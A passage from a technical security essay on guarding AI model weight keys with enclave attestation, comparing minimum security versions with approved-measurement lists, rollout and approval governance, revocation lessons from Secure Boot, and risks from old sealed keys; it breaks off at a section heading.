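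If Key Vault supports only `equals`, the operator could move the comparison into Azure Attestation, which has a policy language of its own. According to Microsoft's *Claim and claim rules*, this language can compare integers with `>=` and add new claims to the token. A rule might look like this, though it is a sketch rather than a published example:

```text
[type=="x-ms-sgx-svn", issuer=="AttestationService", value>=2]
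  => issue(type="svn-ok", value=true);
```

Key Vault would then check that `svn-ok` equals true. The rule should name the issuer because clients can add their own claims to the evidence. The operator would also need a private instance of Azure Attestation, named as the authority in the key policy, because the shared instances don't apply the operator's rule.

Microsoft says a token stays valid for eight hours. If the intruder gets a token for 1.1 just before the operator raises the minimum, the token still contains `svn-ok`, and Key Vault may accept it until it expires. A comparison in Key Vault would avoid this weakness. The attestation policy can set a token's validity in minutes, so the operator should choose a short period.

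Microsoft's examples for confidential virtual machines are less strict than those for SGX. One requires only genuine AMD SEV-SNP hardware and a configuration that complies with Azure's rules, and another adds the identifier of a particular virtual machine. Neither checks which release is running. The sample token in the guide includes a launch measurement and a guest SVN, which a policy could use. The operator should first find out whose software that SVN describes, because a cloud provider may supply and sign the part of a ready-made virtual machine that the hardware measures.

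**AWS KMS.** The key service at Amazon's cloud business compares register values from a Nitro attestation with strings in the policy. An exact list for the operator's two good releases would contain this condition:

```json
"StringEqualsIgnoreCase": {
  "kms:RecipientAttestation:ImageSha384": [
    "<PCR0 of release 1.2>",
    "<PCR0 of release 1.3>"
  ]
}
```

AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* also describes conditions on individual registers. The operator could create a signer-only policy by using `kms:RecipientAttestation:PCR8` to require a particular signing certificate. There is no condition for SVN. AWS's *Condition keys for NitroTPM*, which covers another kind of attested virtual machine, also lists only conditions with string values.

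If the operator changes certificates with each security fix, signing releases 1.0 and 1.1 with certificate A and 1.2 and 1.3 with certificate B, a policy that accepts only B works like a minimum security version number of 2. If each certificate also has its own private key, the policy gives protection that a real minimum doesn't, because someone who steals A's key after the operator stops accepting A can't use it to get the weight key.

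A request without a valid attestation fails these conditions, but a condition restricts only the policy statement that contains it. If another statement allows an administrator's account to decrypt without an attestation, the administrator can do so outside an enclave. Azure policies can have a similar problem, because a policy can list several alternatives under `anyOf` and a request has to satisfy only one. If an engineer adds a strict alternative but leaves the old signer-only one in place, the policy still accepts 1.1.

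**Azure confidential containers.** Here the minimum version is one level further from the key. A container is a packaged program, and a container policy specifies which containers may run inside the virtual machine. The attestation includes a hash of this policy, and Microsoft's example of a key policy compares it exactly:

```json
{ "claim": "x-ms-sevsnpvm-hostdata", "equals": "532eaabd..." }
```

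The container policy can import fragments, which are separately signed pieces of policy. Each import has a `minimum_svn` field, the lowest fragment version it accepts. Microsoft's command-line tool for making fragments includes an option to set it:

```text
az confcom acifragmentgen --generate-import
    --fragment-path loader.rego.cose --minimum-svn 2
```

Software inside the virtual machine, not Key Vault, checks this number when it loads the fragment. The supplier can therefore publish a new fragment without anyone editing the key policy. But raising the minimum changes the container policy's hash, so somebody has to add the new hash to the key policy and delete the old one. If the old hash remains, an intruder can start the virtual machine with the old container policy, whose minimum is 1, and supply an old fragment. A forgotten entry in an exact list causes the same problem.

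**CoRIM.** The most precise definition of a minimum version comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. IETF's *CoRIM* (2026) is a draft format in which a supplier publishes the values that a verifier should expect in an attestation. It marks a minimum SVN with the tag 553:

```text
1: 553(2)    / SVN must be at least 2 /
1: 552(2)    / SVN must be exactly 2 /
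```

The 1 before the colon identifies the SVN field. An attested SVN of *v* matches the supplier's published minimum of *m* when *m* ≤ *v*. A number with tag 552, or with no tag, matches only the same number, so a supplier who left out tag 553 would lock out release 1.4 as soon as its SVN rose to 3. If the attestation contains no SVN, the comparison fails.

Unlike with SVNs, the draft lets a verifier check only whether two ordinary version strings are equal, not which is later, because suppliers number their releases in many ways. The draft describes SVNs below the minimum as "unsafe for normal use". If several SVNs are in use, a release below the highest one may or may not be unsafe, and the supplier settles this by publishing the minimum. That matches the operator's reason for keeping 1.2 as a fallback. CoRIM only describes the expected values, so a deployment still needs a verifier to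 apply them and a key service to act on the result.

A recent proposal for model weights seems closer to an exact list. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, which the confidential computing company OPAQUE has released as a developer preview. A model's builder signs the conditions under which others may decrypt the weights. A key broker then checks a measurement of the running workload, along with certificates, signatures, revocation status and a single-use challenge, and releases nothing if any check fails. The builder can withdraw access later. The article mentions no minimum version, so refusing 1.1 would presumably mean changing the signed conditions.

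### Combining a list with a minimum

An operator can require both an approved measurement and a minimum SVN, as Microsoft's third SGX example does with a single measurement. In CoRIM, a supplier can put a hash and a minimum SVN in the same set of expected values, and an attestation must satisfy both.

With only one measurement in the policy, the minimum SVN matters only if someone has signed the same file twice with different SVNs, which SGX allows. It is more useful with a longer list. Suppose the policy still lists all four releases because the operator forgot to delete 1.0 and 1.1, but the operator has set the minimum to 2. The intruder's 1.1 is on the list, but the service refuses it because its SVN is 1. The intruder can get the key with 1.1 only if the operator both leaves the entry in place and fails to raise the minimum.

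The list protects against unapproved builds and most uses of a stolen signing key. However, an attacker with the key can re-sign the code of 1.1 with SVN 2. On SGX the measurement stays the same, so if 1.1 is still on the list, this copy passes both checks. The same attack works on SEV-SNP with a newly signed ID block. The minimum SVN therefore protects against forgotten deletions only while the signing key is safe, and the operator should still delete old entries.

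The policy should join the two conditions with "and". The heading of Microsoft's second SGX example describes a check of the signer "or" the measurement, but the policy below it uses `allOf`, which requires both. If an engineer followed the heading and wrote `anyOf`, the policy would accept any program with the right signer, whatever its measurement.

A combined policy needs every edit that an exact list needs, plus one each time the minimum version rises. It loses the main convenience of a minimum version, so it makes sense mainly for an operator already willing to maintain a list.

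### Whether every release needs a decision

The best reason to keep a list of accepted measurements is that somebody has to decide whether to accept each release. That person can work outside the team that builds the software, compile the published source and check that the measurement matches. A list also excludes signed builds that the operator never meant to ship. Suppose a developer signs a test version of 1.3 that writes parts of memory to a log, and gives it SVN 2. A policy that only requires an SVN of at least 2 would release the key to this build, but a policy that uses a list would not unless somebody had added the build's measurement.

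However, these decisions can become a formality. An operator that ships every week will be tempted to let the build server add each new measurement automatically. Anyone who takes over the build server can then approve their own program, so the list offers little more protection than a signer-only policy. The list may even be less secure, because the build server now has permission to edit the key policy. If people make the edits by hand instead, more of them need that permission, and a malicious edit is harder to notice among dozens of routine ones.

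A minimum version avoids most of these edits. An individual draft submitted to the IETF describes a related problem with attestation in general, where having to change policy whenever the attested evidence changes may be "a significant adoption blocker". A minimum also lets a patch go out faster. Suppose someone reports a flaw in 1.3 on a Friday evening and the team finishes 1.4, with SVN 3, by midnight. With a minimum of 2, the servers can run 1.4 immediately, whereas with an exact list they have to wait for someone to approve its measurement. That delay matters if outsiders can exploit the flaw by sending a prompt to a running server.

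But installing 1.4 doesn't stop an intruder who has a saved copy of 1.3. The key service will accept that copy until someone raises the minimum to 3, which takes the same permission as editing a list of accepted releases. The operator can't safely raise the minimum until its own servers have moved to 1.4, because both releases need the key during the update. With a minimum, then, the operator doesn't have to approve the new release before an update but still has to edit the policy afterwards.

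The choice probably depends most on how often the software changes. If a small loader like Anthropic's has three or four releases a year, a list of accepted releases with a minimum version takes little work to maintain, and someone can review every entry properly. The accelerator programs that the loader accepts change much more often, so a signer with a minimum version for each program would suit them better. The loader would have to enforce those minimums, because the key service receives only the loader's attestation.

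## Approving a new release and moving the fleet to it

Release 1.2 fixes the leak in the invented operator's enclave software. When the team finishes it, all 1,000 servers still run 1.1, and the key policy lists the measurements of 1.0 and 1.1. The operator has to move every server to 1.2 and then stop the key service from accepting the old releases. An enclave requests the weight key when it starts, so a mistake in the policy often has no effect until a server restarts.

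### From build to removal

1. Build the release. The build server compiles 1.2 and signs it with SVN 2, and a second person compiles the same source on another machine. If the two images differ, either the build isn't reproducible or someone has tampered with a machine, and the release should wait until the team knows which.

2. Compute the expected measurement. The operator can calculate it from the image, or start the image on a test server and read the attestation. Phala, a company that hosts enclaves, tells its customers to do the second. This is easier, but it records whatever the test server actually ran. Settings can change the measurement too. Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Dstack*, describe Phala's open-source framework for enclaves. On Intel TDX, the virtual machine's firmware records its processor, memory and device configuration in a runtime register. A production server with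 more memory than the test server could therefore run the right image and still get no key.

3. Review the change. The people who approve a policy edit see only a hash, which tells them nothing about the code. Lit Protocol's *Upgrade Governance* sets out what the approvers of one live dstack service check first. They confirm that the image came from a reviewed commit, recompute the hash themselves and read the differences from the current release. If they skip all this, nothing visibly fails.

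4. Add the release to the key policy. The edit has to take effect before any server starts 1.2. Otherwise the new enclave boots normally, but the key service refuses it and it can't serve the model. A policy that checks only the signer and a minimum version doesn't need this step.

5. Update a few servers, perhaps 10. The operator checks that they get the key, load the weights and answer prompts, and restarts one to see that it gets the key again. If 1.2 crashes, the other 990 servers are unaffected.

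6. Update the rest in batches, small enough for the remaining servers to carry the traffic. A batch may fail because its servers differ from the first 10, for instance in their drivers.

7. Remove the old releases. If someone does this too early, servers still on 1.1 keep working, because they already hold the key, but they can't get it again after a restart. A power cut could then take out a whole rack of them, days after the edit that caused the problem. If nobody does it at all, the fleet runs perfectly and the intruder can still use 1.1.

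Trying a release on a few servers may miss faults that occur only when two releases run side by side. Microsoft's *5.x to 6.0 Migration Guide*, for the Confidential Consortium Framework discussed below, describes a fault in which servers on the first two 6.0 releases could crash if a server on an older release took over as leader after one on a newer release had led. A trial in which the leader never changed would not have revealed it. Inference servers depend less on one another, but a key service that runs on several enclaves has the same kind of leader.

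A key service can also refuse a key for reasons unrelated to the release. According to *Device Management*, Phala's key service checks an identifier derived from the server's hardware as well as the software's hash. A BIOS or microcode update can change that identifier, and the server then can't start even an approved release. An operator that updates firmware and enclave software in the same maintenance window could easily blame the wrong update. The key service should therefore log which check failed as well as the measurement it received.

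### The Consortium's guidance

*Confidential Workload Upgrade Governance*, published in August 2025 by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, recommends the same order of edits. The policy should accept both the old and the new version before deployment begins. The operator then removes the old version from the policy if the update succeeds, or the new version if it fails.

According to the guidance, the overlap is needed because servers that have not yet been updated would fail attestation if the policy switched from old to new in one step. This would cause downtime or intermittent failures.

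This works well for the update from 1.2 to 1.3, since both releases are safe, but less well when the old release is flawed. The Consortium acknowledges that an organisation's rules may set a deadline for updating every system after a serious vulnerability, but its sequence is the same for a security fix as for a new feature. Even if the update to 1.2 succeeds, the key service accepts the flawed 1.1 until the last server has moved. If the update fails, the policy ends up accepting only releases that leak.

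An intruder who controls one of the first 10 servers may also be able to make the update fail. They can stop the 1.2 enclave or cut its network traffic, which makes 1.2 look unreliable. An operator that followed the guidance without further checks would then withdraw the fix. When one server in 10 fails, it seems wise to examine that server and try the release on others before withdrawing it.

### How long the flawed release stays trusted

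The overlap lasts from the moment 1.2 enters the policy until someone removes 1.1. Its length is the time spent watching the first servers, plus the number of batches multiplied by the time per batch, plus a final check that no server still runs 1.1. Here are two possible speeds for the 1,000 servers:

| | Cautious rollout | Urgent rollout |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 servers | Watched for 2 days | Watched for 1 hour |
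| Other 990 servers | 20 batches of up to 50, one a day | 10 batches of up to 100, 30 minutes each |
| Final check | 1 day | 1 hour |
| 1.1 remains accepted for | 23 days | 7 hours |

The flawed release stays trusted almost 80 times as long under the cautious rollout as under the urgent one. But the urgent rollout takes a tenth of the fleet out of service at a time, so it needs spare capacity or a period of low demand, and a fault that takes a day to appear would reach all 1,000 servers. Neither figure includes the time the team spends writing and reviewing the fix before 1.2 enters the policy.

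During the cautious rollout, an outsider who sends malformed messages to running servers finds fewer vulnerable ones each day. By the end of day 12, 510 servers run version 1.2. But an intruder with a saved copy of version 1.1 can use it as easily as on the first day, because the key service will accept it until day 23, even on a server the operator has already updated.

A few slow servers can therefore cancel the benefit of a fast rollout. If the 40 servers with the old driver must wait three weeks for a new one, 1.1 stays in the policy for three weeks, even though the other 960 servers finished on the first day. RAND notes that attackers sometimes exploit a flaw within days of its patch, so even 23 days looks too long for a leak of this kind.

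### Keeping a way back

Operators keep the previous release in the policy so that they can return to it in an outage. Lit Protocol keeps old hashes in its policy by default as a convenience, so its engineers can redeploy an earlier image without a new approval. To forbid a vulnerable version, the approvers have to remove its hash in a separate action.

For the update from 1.1 to 1.2, the ordinary fallback restores the leak. The operator has three ways to limit this.

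The operator can ship 1.1.1, a build of the old branch with the fix backported, before 1.2. Because the change is small, the operator can use the urgent rollout and remove 1.0 and 1.1 after 7 hours. It can then move to 1.2 over 23 days, with 1.1.1 as a safe fallback. This requires testing and approving an additional release and restarting most of the fleet a second time. If the fix itself causes the crash, 1.1.1 will crash too.

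A **time limit on the overlap** makes the policy entry for 1.1 expire on a set date unless someone extends it. Nobody has to remember to delete the entry, and an unfinished rollout causes an outage that somebody will notice. The limit should be a little longer than the planned rollout. It depends on the key service's clock, so an attacker who can set the clock back can keep 1.1 approved. It is also tempting to extend the limit every time a few servers are late.

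The operator can accept 1.1 only from servers it hasn't updated yet, by removing each server from the list of permitted 1.1 hosts as it updates that server. This requires the attestation to identify the server as well as the software. On AMD SEV-SNP, the chip identifier can identify the server. In the cautious rollout, this measure ends an average server's exposure to the attack after about 12 days instead of 23. If the operator suspects that someone has taken over particular servers, it can update those first.

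This last method is weaker against an intruder who controls several servers, because they need only one that is still on the list, and they can obstruct its update. It also requires a policy that ties a release to particular servers. Dstack checks both software and hardware, but Phala's *Understanding Onchain KMS* describes two independent lists. A server on the hardware list can run any release on the software list. The operator would need a rule like this sketch, which also includes a time limit:

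```text
accept release 1.2 from any server in the fleet
accept release 1.1 only if
    the server is on the "not yet updated" list
    and the date is before the deadline
```

Building 1.1.1 first looks like the best choice when the fix is small enough to port quickly. When it isn't, the other two methods are useful, and they work better together.

### Approval by authorised staff

In the simplest arrangement, a few employees can each edit the key policy, so any one of them can approve a release. The key services at AWS and Azure work this way if the operator adds no further controls. An employee can approve an urgent fix in minutes, even if the others are absent. But an intruder who takes over any of their accounts can approve a program that copies out the weight key, so each additional employee with this permission gives an attacker another account to try.

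Requiring several approvals reduces this risk but makes absences more likely to block a change. If a change needs *k* approvals from *n* people, it can still be approved with up to *n* − *k* of them away, and an intruder has to control *k* accounts to approve it.

| Approval rule | Approvers who can be absent | Accounts an intruder needs |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 3 employees | 2 | 1 |
| 2 of 4, as at Lit Protocol | 2 | 2 |
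| 3 of 4, a strict majority | 1 | 3 |
| 4 of 6, Phala's example for production | 2 | 4 |

These figures assume that the approvers' accounts are separate. If all six keep their signing keys on laptops that one administrator manages, an intruder may need only the administrator's account.

### A vote recorded by the system

An operator could build its key service on Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), which runs one service on several enclaves, called nodes, that keep a shared ledger. Members of the service vote on proposals, and a script called the constitution sets the rules for counting votes. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (2023) shows ledger entries from one such vote. A member proposes to trust node 3 and remove node 0, two members vote in favour, and the ledger records the two ballots and the change in the nodes' status. An auditor can later see who approved what,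 which may be harder to establish from a cloud provider's administration logs.

Microsoft's *Code Upgrade* describes the upgrade of a three-node service. The members first register the measurement of the new code, then add three new nodes, so six are running. The operators retire the old nodes one by one, and the members remove the old code version last. The service can't accept writes for a few seconds when its leader changes, but it can answer reads throughout. The sequence is the same as the Consortium's, including the overlap between old and new versions.

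Microsoft's *Governance* gives an example of a strict majority in which three of four members must agree. If two are absent when an urgent fix arrives, the service can neither approve the new release nor remove the old one. An engineer who runs the machines but isn't a member can't apply a security patch. To avoid this, the constitution can name an "operating member" who may approve new code without the others. But Microsoft acknowledges that this member could then approve code that bypasses the remaining rules. For a weight key, that amounts to permission to read the weights.

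A voting system can also lock out its own operator, because the nodes must be running to record a vote. Microsoft's *Common Governance Operations* advises replacing one node at a time. If most nodes stop, the rest can't form the majority needed to admit new ones. An engineer who hears that the old code is vulnerable may want to stop all the old nodes at once, but would then have to run a disaster recovery.

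Since version 6.0, CCF can also refuse nodes whose platform version is below a minimum set for each processor model. New services set these minimums automatically, but members of an older service have to vote to add them. According to the Microsoft migration guide, new nodes may fail to join if they don't. This could happen even after the members approve the right software, if they don't know that they also have to vote on the minimums.

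Dstack keeps the list of approved releases in a smart contract, a program on a public blockchain. In the process Zhou and colleagues describe, developers submit the hash of a new release, the designated signers approve it, and the contract adds it to the list once there are enough signatures. The key service, which also runs in enclaves, follows the list and begins to give the new release its keys. Phala's *Multisig and Governance* notes that the running enclave continues to serve traffic on the old release until the whole process is finished. If an absent approver delays a fix, the flawed release therefore stays in use without users noticing.

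Phala also recommends a delay of 24 to 72 hours in production between approval and effect, so that others can object to a suspicious change. Lit Protocol has no such delay. For the invented operator, the delay would be longer than the urgent rollout itself. If removals wait too, and the approvers submit the removal of 1.1 only after the last server has moved, the key service starts refusing 1.1 between 55 and 151 hours after the approval of 1.2. Submitting both changes together cuts this to between 31 and 79 hours, but someone must then make sure nobody carries out the removal before the rollout ends. The operator can't shorten the delay in an emergency, because Phala applies the current delay to any change that shortens it.

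The missing approver may work for another company. Lit Protocol's four signers control which releases of its software can get keys, but Phala's signers control the list of operating system images. If the flaw is in the operating system, Lit Protocol has to wait for Phala to approve a fixed image. There is also less outside evidence about dstack's key service than about some other parts of the framework, since zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* left parts of the key service unreviewed and recommended a further audit.

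### Handover from the old enclave

An operator can also put the approval rule inside the enclave that already holds the key. *It Takes Two to #MeToo* (Harnik, Ta-Shma and Tsfadia, 2018) describes a system for storing harassment complaints that nobody, including its administrators, can read until two complaints name the same person. A group of identical SGX enclaves shares the encryption key. An enclave gives the key to a second enclave only if the second has the same measurement and enough administrators have signed a lease for it (a permission with an expiry date).

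With this rule alone, the key could never reach a corrected release, since any correction changes the measurement. Harnik and colleagues therefore propose that the first release's code include an exception allowing an enclave with a different measurement to receive the key if it presents enough "special leases". They want these leases to be very rare and to require consent from people beyond the usual administrators, such as senior managers. They acknowledge that the exception undermines the system's main guarantee, that no human can retrieve the key.

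*Keys in the Clouds* (2018) proposes a similar handover for a service that stores many users' keys. Each user authorises the new enclave's measurement with a password, and the old enclave checks the new enclave's attestation before transferring that user's keys. An absent user delays only the transfer of their own keys, but a weight key isn't divided among users, so one missing approval can hold up the whole fleet.

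*On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes a more permissive design. A trusted program on the device transfers the old enclave's state to a new one if both have the same signer's public key, then immediately destroys the old enclave. An urgent fix needs no separate approval of its measurement, and the two releases barely overlap on that device. But the operator can no longer easily return to the old release. A handover rule for weight keys would also have to compare SVNs, because otherwise release 1.2 could pass the key to release 1.1.

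Handover works poorly for replacing a flawed release, because the old enclave both holds the key and controls who else can get it. An intruder who can run code inside 1.1 doesn't need to satisfy its approval rule. The rule is also hard to change quickly. In Harnik and colleagues' design, the administrators' public keys and the conditions for an upgrade are part of the enclave's code, so replacing an administrator who has left would itself require an upgrade. If too few of the required approvers can be reached, nobody else can authorise the fix, and the operator has to keep running the flawed release or shut the service down.

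## Withdrawing trust from an old release

When the cautious rollout ends on day 23, all 1,000 servers run release 1.2, but the key service still accepts the two releases that can leak the weights. The operator can change that with one edit to the key policy, but the edit affects only later requests for the weight key. It does nothing about an old enclave that already holds the key, a copy of the key on a server's disk, or a key that an intruder has already stolen.

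### Four ways to refuse an old release

To stop trusting releases 1.0 and 1.1, the operator can raise the minimum version to 2, delete their measurements from its list of accepted releases, put the releases on a deny list, or let their approvals expire. A deny list names releases that the key service refuses even if they pass its other checks. The key service must also check the signer, because a deny list alone would let in any program an attacker wrote.

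| Method | If the operator forgets | If something blocks the change |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum version | All old releases keep access | All old releases keep access |
| Delete a measurement | That release keeps access | That release keeps access, but the operator may still be able to delete others |
| Add to a deny list | That release keeps access | The key service goes on using its last copy of the list |
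| Let an approval expire | An old release loses access, but so does a current one that nobody renews | Renewals stop, and in the end no release can get the key |

With any method except expiry, an intruder benefits from a delay in withdrawing 1.1 and can cause one. A careful operator won't raise the minimum security version number while a server still seems to need 1.1, so an intruder can keep 1.1 approved by blocking the update on one server. The operator should therefore set a date to withdraw 1.1 even if some servers still run it, and treat those servers as lost.

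With a deny list, an operator that relies on a minimum version can block a single bad release without new signatures or a new SVN. But someone has to know about a bad release to list it, so a forgotten build like the single-rack variant of 1.1 would keep its access. If the key service downloads the list from another machine, an intruder on the network can also block the download, leaving the service with an old list that lacks 1.1. The service could refuse all requests once its copy is a day old, but then the intruder can cause an outage.

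Approvals that expire sooner cut off an old release faster but leave the operator less time to fix failed renewals. Suppose each approval lasts seven days and the operator renews approvals daily for the releases it still trusts. Once it stops renewing 1.1, that release loses access within seven days, even if every approver is unreachable. If renewals for 1.2 fail, the operator has about six days to repair them before servers that restart can no longer get a key. If approvals last 24 hours and are renewed every six hours, 1.1 loses access within a day, but the operator has only about 18 hours to fix a fault.

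An intruder who can block renewals could shut the service down by letting approvals expire. For a weight key, a temporary outage seems better than a theft that can't be undone. The outage would also spread slowly, since running servers already hold the key. The greater risk is probably a script that renews every approval on the list, including the one for 1.1, which would leave the operator with an ordinary list whose approvals never expire.

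For this operator, the natural choice is to raise the minimum SVN to 2, with expiring approvals as a fallback in case nobody raises it. A deny list is useful for the rarer case where only one of several releases with the same SVN is bad.

### How Secure Boot withdraws old software

In February 2025 the security company Akamai described a signed Windows enclave module with a known flaw that attackers might use to run malware inside an enclave. Much more evidence comes from Secure Boot, a PC firmware feature that checks the signature on a boot loader before running it. The boot loader is the program that starts the operating system. The firmware stores a list of trusted certificates and hashes, called db, and a deny list, called dbx. An attacker with administrator rights can copy an old signed boot loader onto the PC and exploit its flaw, much as the intruder does with 1.1.

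In 2020 a flaw called BootHole affected GRUB, a boot loader that many Linux systems use. Many vendors had signed many versions, and most versions needed their own entry on the deny list. According to *SBAT.md*, the design document for shim, a small loader that starts GRUB, the response added 3 certificates and 150 hashes. These took up 10 kB of the 32 kB that firmware typically has for the list. With earlier entries, the list could reach almost 15 kB, so two more responses of that size would have filled the space. Revoking Microsoft's signing certificates would have saved space but blocked far too much, since even the narrowest certificate generally covers a whole year of signed software.

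A key service won't run out of space, because thousands of hashes fit in a file on a server. But someone still has to find every bad image, and the response to BootHole took many months of staff time at each organisation involved.

The shim project and Microsoft therefore introduced generation numbers, which work like SVNs. The PC stores a minimum for each component, and this entry stays the same size however many old versions it blocks. A PC's stored minimums might include these two lines:

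```text
grub,4
grub.vendorc,2
```

The first line applies to every vendor's GRUB and the second only to Vendor C's. In the design document's example, Vendor C merges a fix incorrectly and ships a vulnerable program with the global number 4. It then corrects the program and raises its own number to 2, so the other vendors don't have to release anything. The invented operator could number its two branches the same way, with a shared number for flaws in common code and a separate number for each branch's own flaws.

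The document also explains how to retire a product that no longer gets fixes. The vendor raises the product's minimum security version number above the highest number in any signed copy, including unreleased ones. Once the 40 servers have their new driver, the operator could retire the old branch this way, which would also block any forgotten test builds from it.

#### BlackLotus

BlackLotus is malware that runs before Windows starts. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw it exploits, but BlackLotus replaces the current Windows boot manager with an old signed one that still has the flaw. Microsoft couldn't block all the old boot managers by hash, because the hashes of more than ten years' worth of them would not fit in the deny list. It listed only a few and blocked the others with a policy based on version numbers.

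On 9 May 2023, Microsoft released a fix that was "disabled by default" (Microsoft, 2023), so it gave no protection until an administrator applied the revocations by hand. Ogbuanya (April 2024) wrote in *Revoking vulnerable Windows boot managers* that Microsoft had found multiple ways around the version policy. Microsoft now planned to revoke the 2011 certificate that had signed all the earlier Windows boot managers.

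In July 2024 Microsoft added an SVN to the boot manager. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) explains that the boot manager compares its SVN with one stored in the firmware and does not run if its own is lower. Older boot managers don't contain this check, so the SVN protects a PC only if the firmware also rejects the 2011 certificate. A key service avoids this problem because the service, rather than the old enclave, compares the numbers.

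Revoking the certificate can stop a PC from starting. It blocks old recovery drives and network boot servers, and an administrator can't undo it while Secure Boot is on, even by reformatting the disk. Microsoft found that some virtual machines on VMware wouldn't start afterwards, and it withheld the change from certain HP and Qualcomm-based devices until their firmware was fixed. Generation numbers have caused similar trouble. Burmashev (2024), in *SBAT revocation mechanism and managing it in Linux distributions*, notes that some vendors' updates that year broke PCs with two operating systems.

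In March 2026 a Microsoft employee confirmed that Windows still didn't apply the revocation or the SVN automatically, because of recovery media and network boot (Microsoft, 2026). In June, three years after the first fix, Microsoft still had no date for enforcing the revocation. The invented operator has an easier job because it has one key service to change instead of millions of PCs, and it can lower the minimum again if 1.2 fails. But it also has recovery images and spare servers, and any that still contain 1.1 will get no key in an emergency.

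#### The forgotten shims

Attackers can use old versions of the shim loader itself. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* describes 11 vulnerable shims that Microsoft had signed. ESET reported them in February 2026, and Microsoft put them on the deny list on 9 June. All were version 0.9 or older, according to Help Net Security's *No one knows how many old shims can still bypass UEFI Secure Boot* (2026). One, from Oracle Linux, accepts a copy of GRUB with a flaw from 2015. An attacker can bring these files to any PC that trusts the certificate, even if the PC's owner never installed them.

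Generation numbers couldn't solve this, because shims older than version 15.3 don't check them. Nobody could add the 11 shims to the deny list until someone had found them, either. Infosecurity Magazine's *Eleven Vulnerable UEFI Shims Enable Secure Boot Bypass* reports that a public catalogue of submitted shims has existed only since 2017, so nobody knows how many older ones PCs still trust. An operator can avoid this by keeping a record of everything it signs, including test builds.

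The certificate behind these shims expired on 27 June 2026, but Secure Boot doesn't check the expiry date. A PC trusts a loader signed with that certificate until someone removes the certificate from db or adds the loader to dbx. *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that all of the 2011 certificates had expired by 24 October. PCs without the 2023 replacements still start, but they no longer receive fixes for their boot software. *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (Help Net Security, 2026) had described this "degraded security state" in February.

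Expiry thus stopped the fixes and left the old software trusted, which is the opposite of what the hypothetical operator wants. For expiring approvals to work, the key service has to check the expiry date at every request rather than rely only on an end date on the signing certificate.

### Old enclaves that are still running

Withdrawing a release doesn't prevent anyone from starting it. On Intel's developer forum, a user asked how to stop old enclaves from running when customers already had copies. An Intel employee answered that if the application doesn't use attestation, there is "no way to prevent the enclave from executing" without changing the trusted part of the local platform. If the application does use attestation, a remote service can refuse to give the enclave new secrets but can't stop it from running.

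A copy of 1.1 that starts without a key can't decrypt anything. But a copy that started before the policy edit may still hold the weight key if nobody has shut it down. Suppose the intruder starts 1.1 on day 22 and gets the key. The operator removes 1.1 from the policy on day 23, and the intruder sends the malformed message on day 40. The key service receives no request after day 22 that it could refuse.

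The operator can't rely on the server to report that 1.1 has stopped, because the intruder controls the server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key service to decrypt the weights. From this log, the operator can list the servers that got the key for 1.1, and a request from 1.1 on a server that had already moved to 1.2 would be strong evidence of an attack. But a later request from 1.2 doesn't prove that 1.1 has stopped, since one server can run both enclaves. The safest course is to cut the power, from outside the host, to every server on the list. This clears the enclave's memory, and if the intruder then starts 1.1 again, the key service won't give it the key.

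The problem is worse if an enclave attests only once. Anati and colleagues note that many applications will attest rarely, for instance at enrolment, and receive a communication key for later connections. If the invented operator did this, release 1.1 could reconnect with its communication key after the policy edit and request the weight key without showing its SVN. The key service should require a new attestation every time it sends the weight key, or cancel an old release's communication keys when it withdraws trust from that release.

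The operator could also have the enclave check every hour with the key service that its release is still acceptable, and erase the key and weights if the service rejects the release or doesn't respond. This would limit how long an old enclave keeps the key, but only if the enclave runs normally. Someone who has already exploited the flaw can disable the check, and the host can pause the enclave so that the check never comes due. A long outage of the key service would also stop the whole fleet.

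If the flaw is serious and approvers needed for the policy edit are unavailable, the operator can take the key service offline. This prevents release 1.1 from getting the key while running servers continue to answer prompts, but no server can restart until the service is back. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the service offline by default for particularly risky models and connecting it only when an enclave needs to decrypt the weights.

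### Keys sealed on a server's disk

An operator may want servers to restart even when the key service is down. To allow this, the enclave can store the data key on the server's disk as a sealed key, encrypted under a key that only certain enclaves on that processor can obtain. An enclave that reads a sealed key doesn't contact the key service, so the key policy has no effect.

On SGX, the enclave gets the encryption key, called the sealing key, from a processor instruction named EGETKEY. The processor calculates the key each time from a secret in the chip and the identity of the requesting enclave, and doesn't store it. Anati and colleagues describe two ways for the enclave to define who may read its data.

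With the stricter option, the sealing key depends on the exact measurement. Any change to the code gives a different sealing key, so releases 1.1 and 1.2 can't read each other's stored data. This suits secrets that a service can replace after a flaw is found. Each new release has to fetch the weight key from the key service at least once, which the operator probably wants anyway.

The looser option uses the signer, the product number and an SVN. In simplified form, the calculation is:

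```text
sealing key = derive(chip secret, OwnerEpoch,
                     signer, product number, requested SVN)

allowed only if requested SVN <= the enclave's own SVN
```

The full calculation has further inputs, including the platform version. OwnerEpoch is a value the machine's owner can set. The processor takes the signer and product number from its own record of the running enclave, so the enclave can't substitute another program's identity. The enclave can choose any SVN up to its own.

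| Release | Own SVN | Sealing key for SVN 1 | Sealing key for SVN 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.1 | 1 | Available | Refused |
| 1.2 and 1.3 | 2 | Available | Available |

A new release can therefore read data from an old one, but an old release can't read data sealed under the new release's number. (AMD uses a chain of hashes to enforce a similar one-way rule for its firmware versions.) Releases 1.2 and 1.3 can read each other's data, so the operator can still go back from 1.3 to 1.2.

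Raising the minimum version stops the key service from releasing keys to old software, but the old software can still unseal secrets it sealed earlier. Suppose release 1.1 sealed the data key on each server last year, using SVN 1. The operator then moves to 1.2 and raises the minimum version in the key policy to 2. The intruder starts 1.1 from the saved copy and gives it last year's sealed file. The processor derives the same sealing key for SVN 1 as it did last year, so 1.1 recovers the data key. The intruder then sends the malformed message and copies the key out. The key service was not involved, so its log has no record of the theft.

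The sealed file can be opened only on the processor that created it, which limits the attack to servers the intruder controls. But on those servers, release 1.1 can open the file for as long as the processor works and OwnerEpoch stays the same.

### What re-sealing has to include

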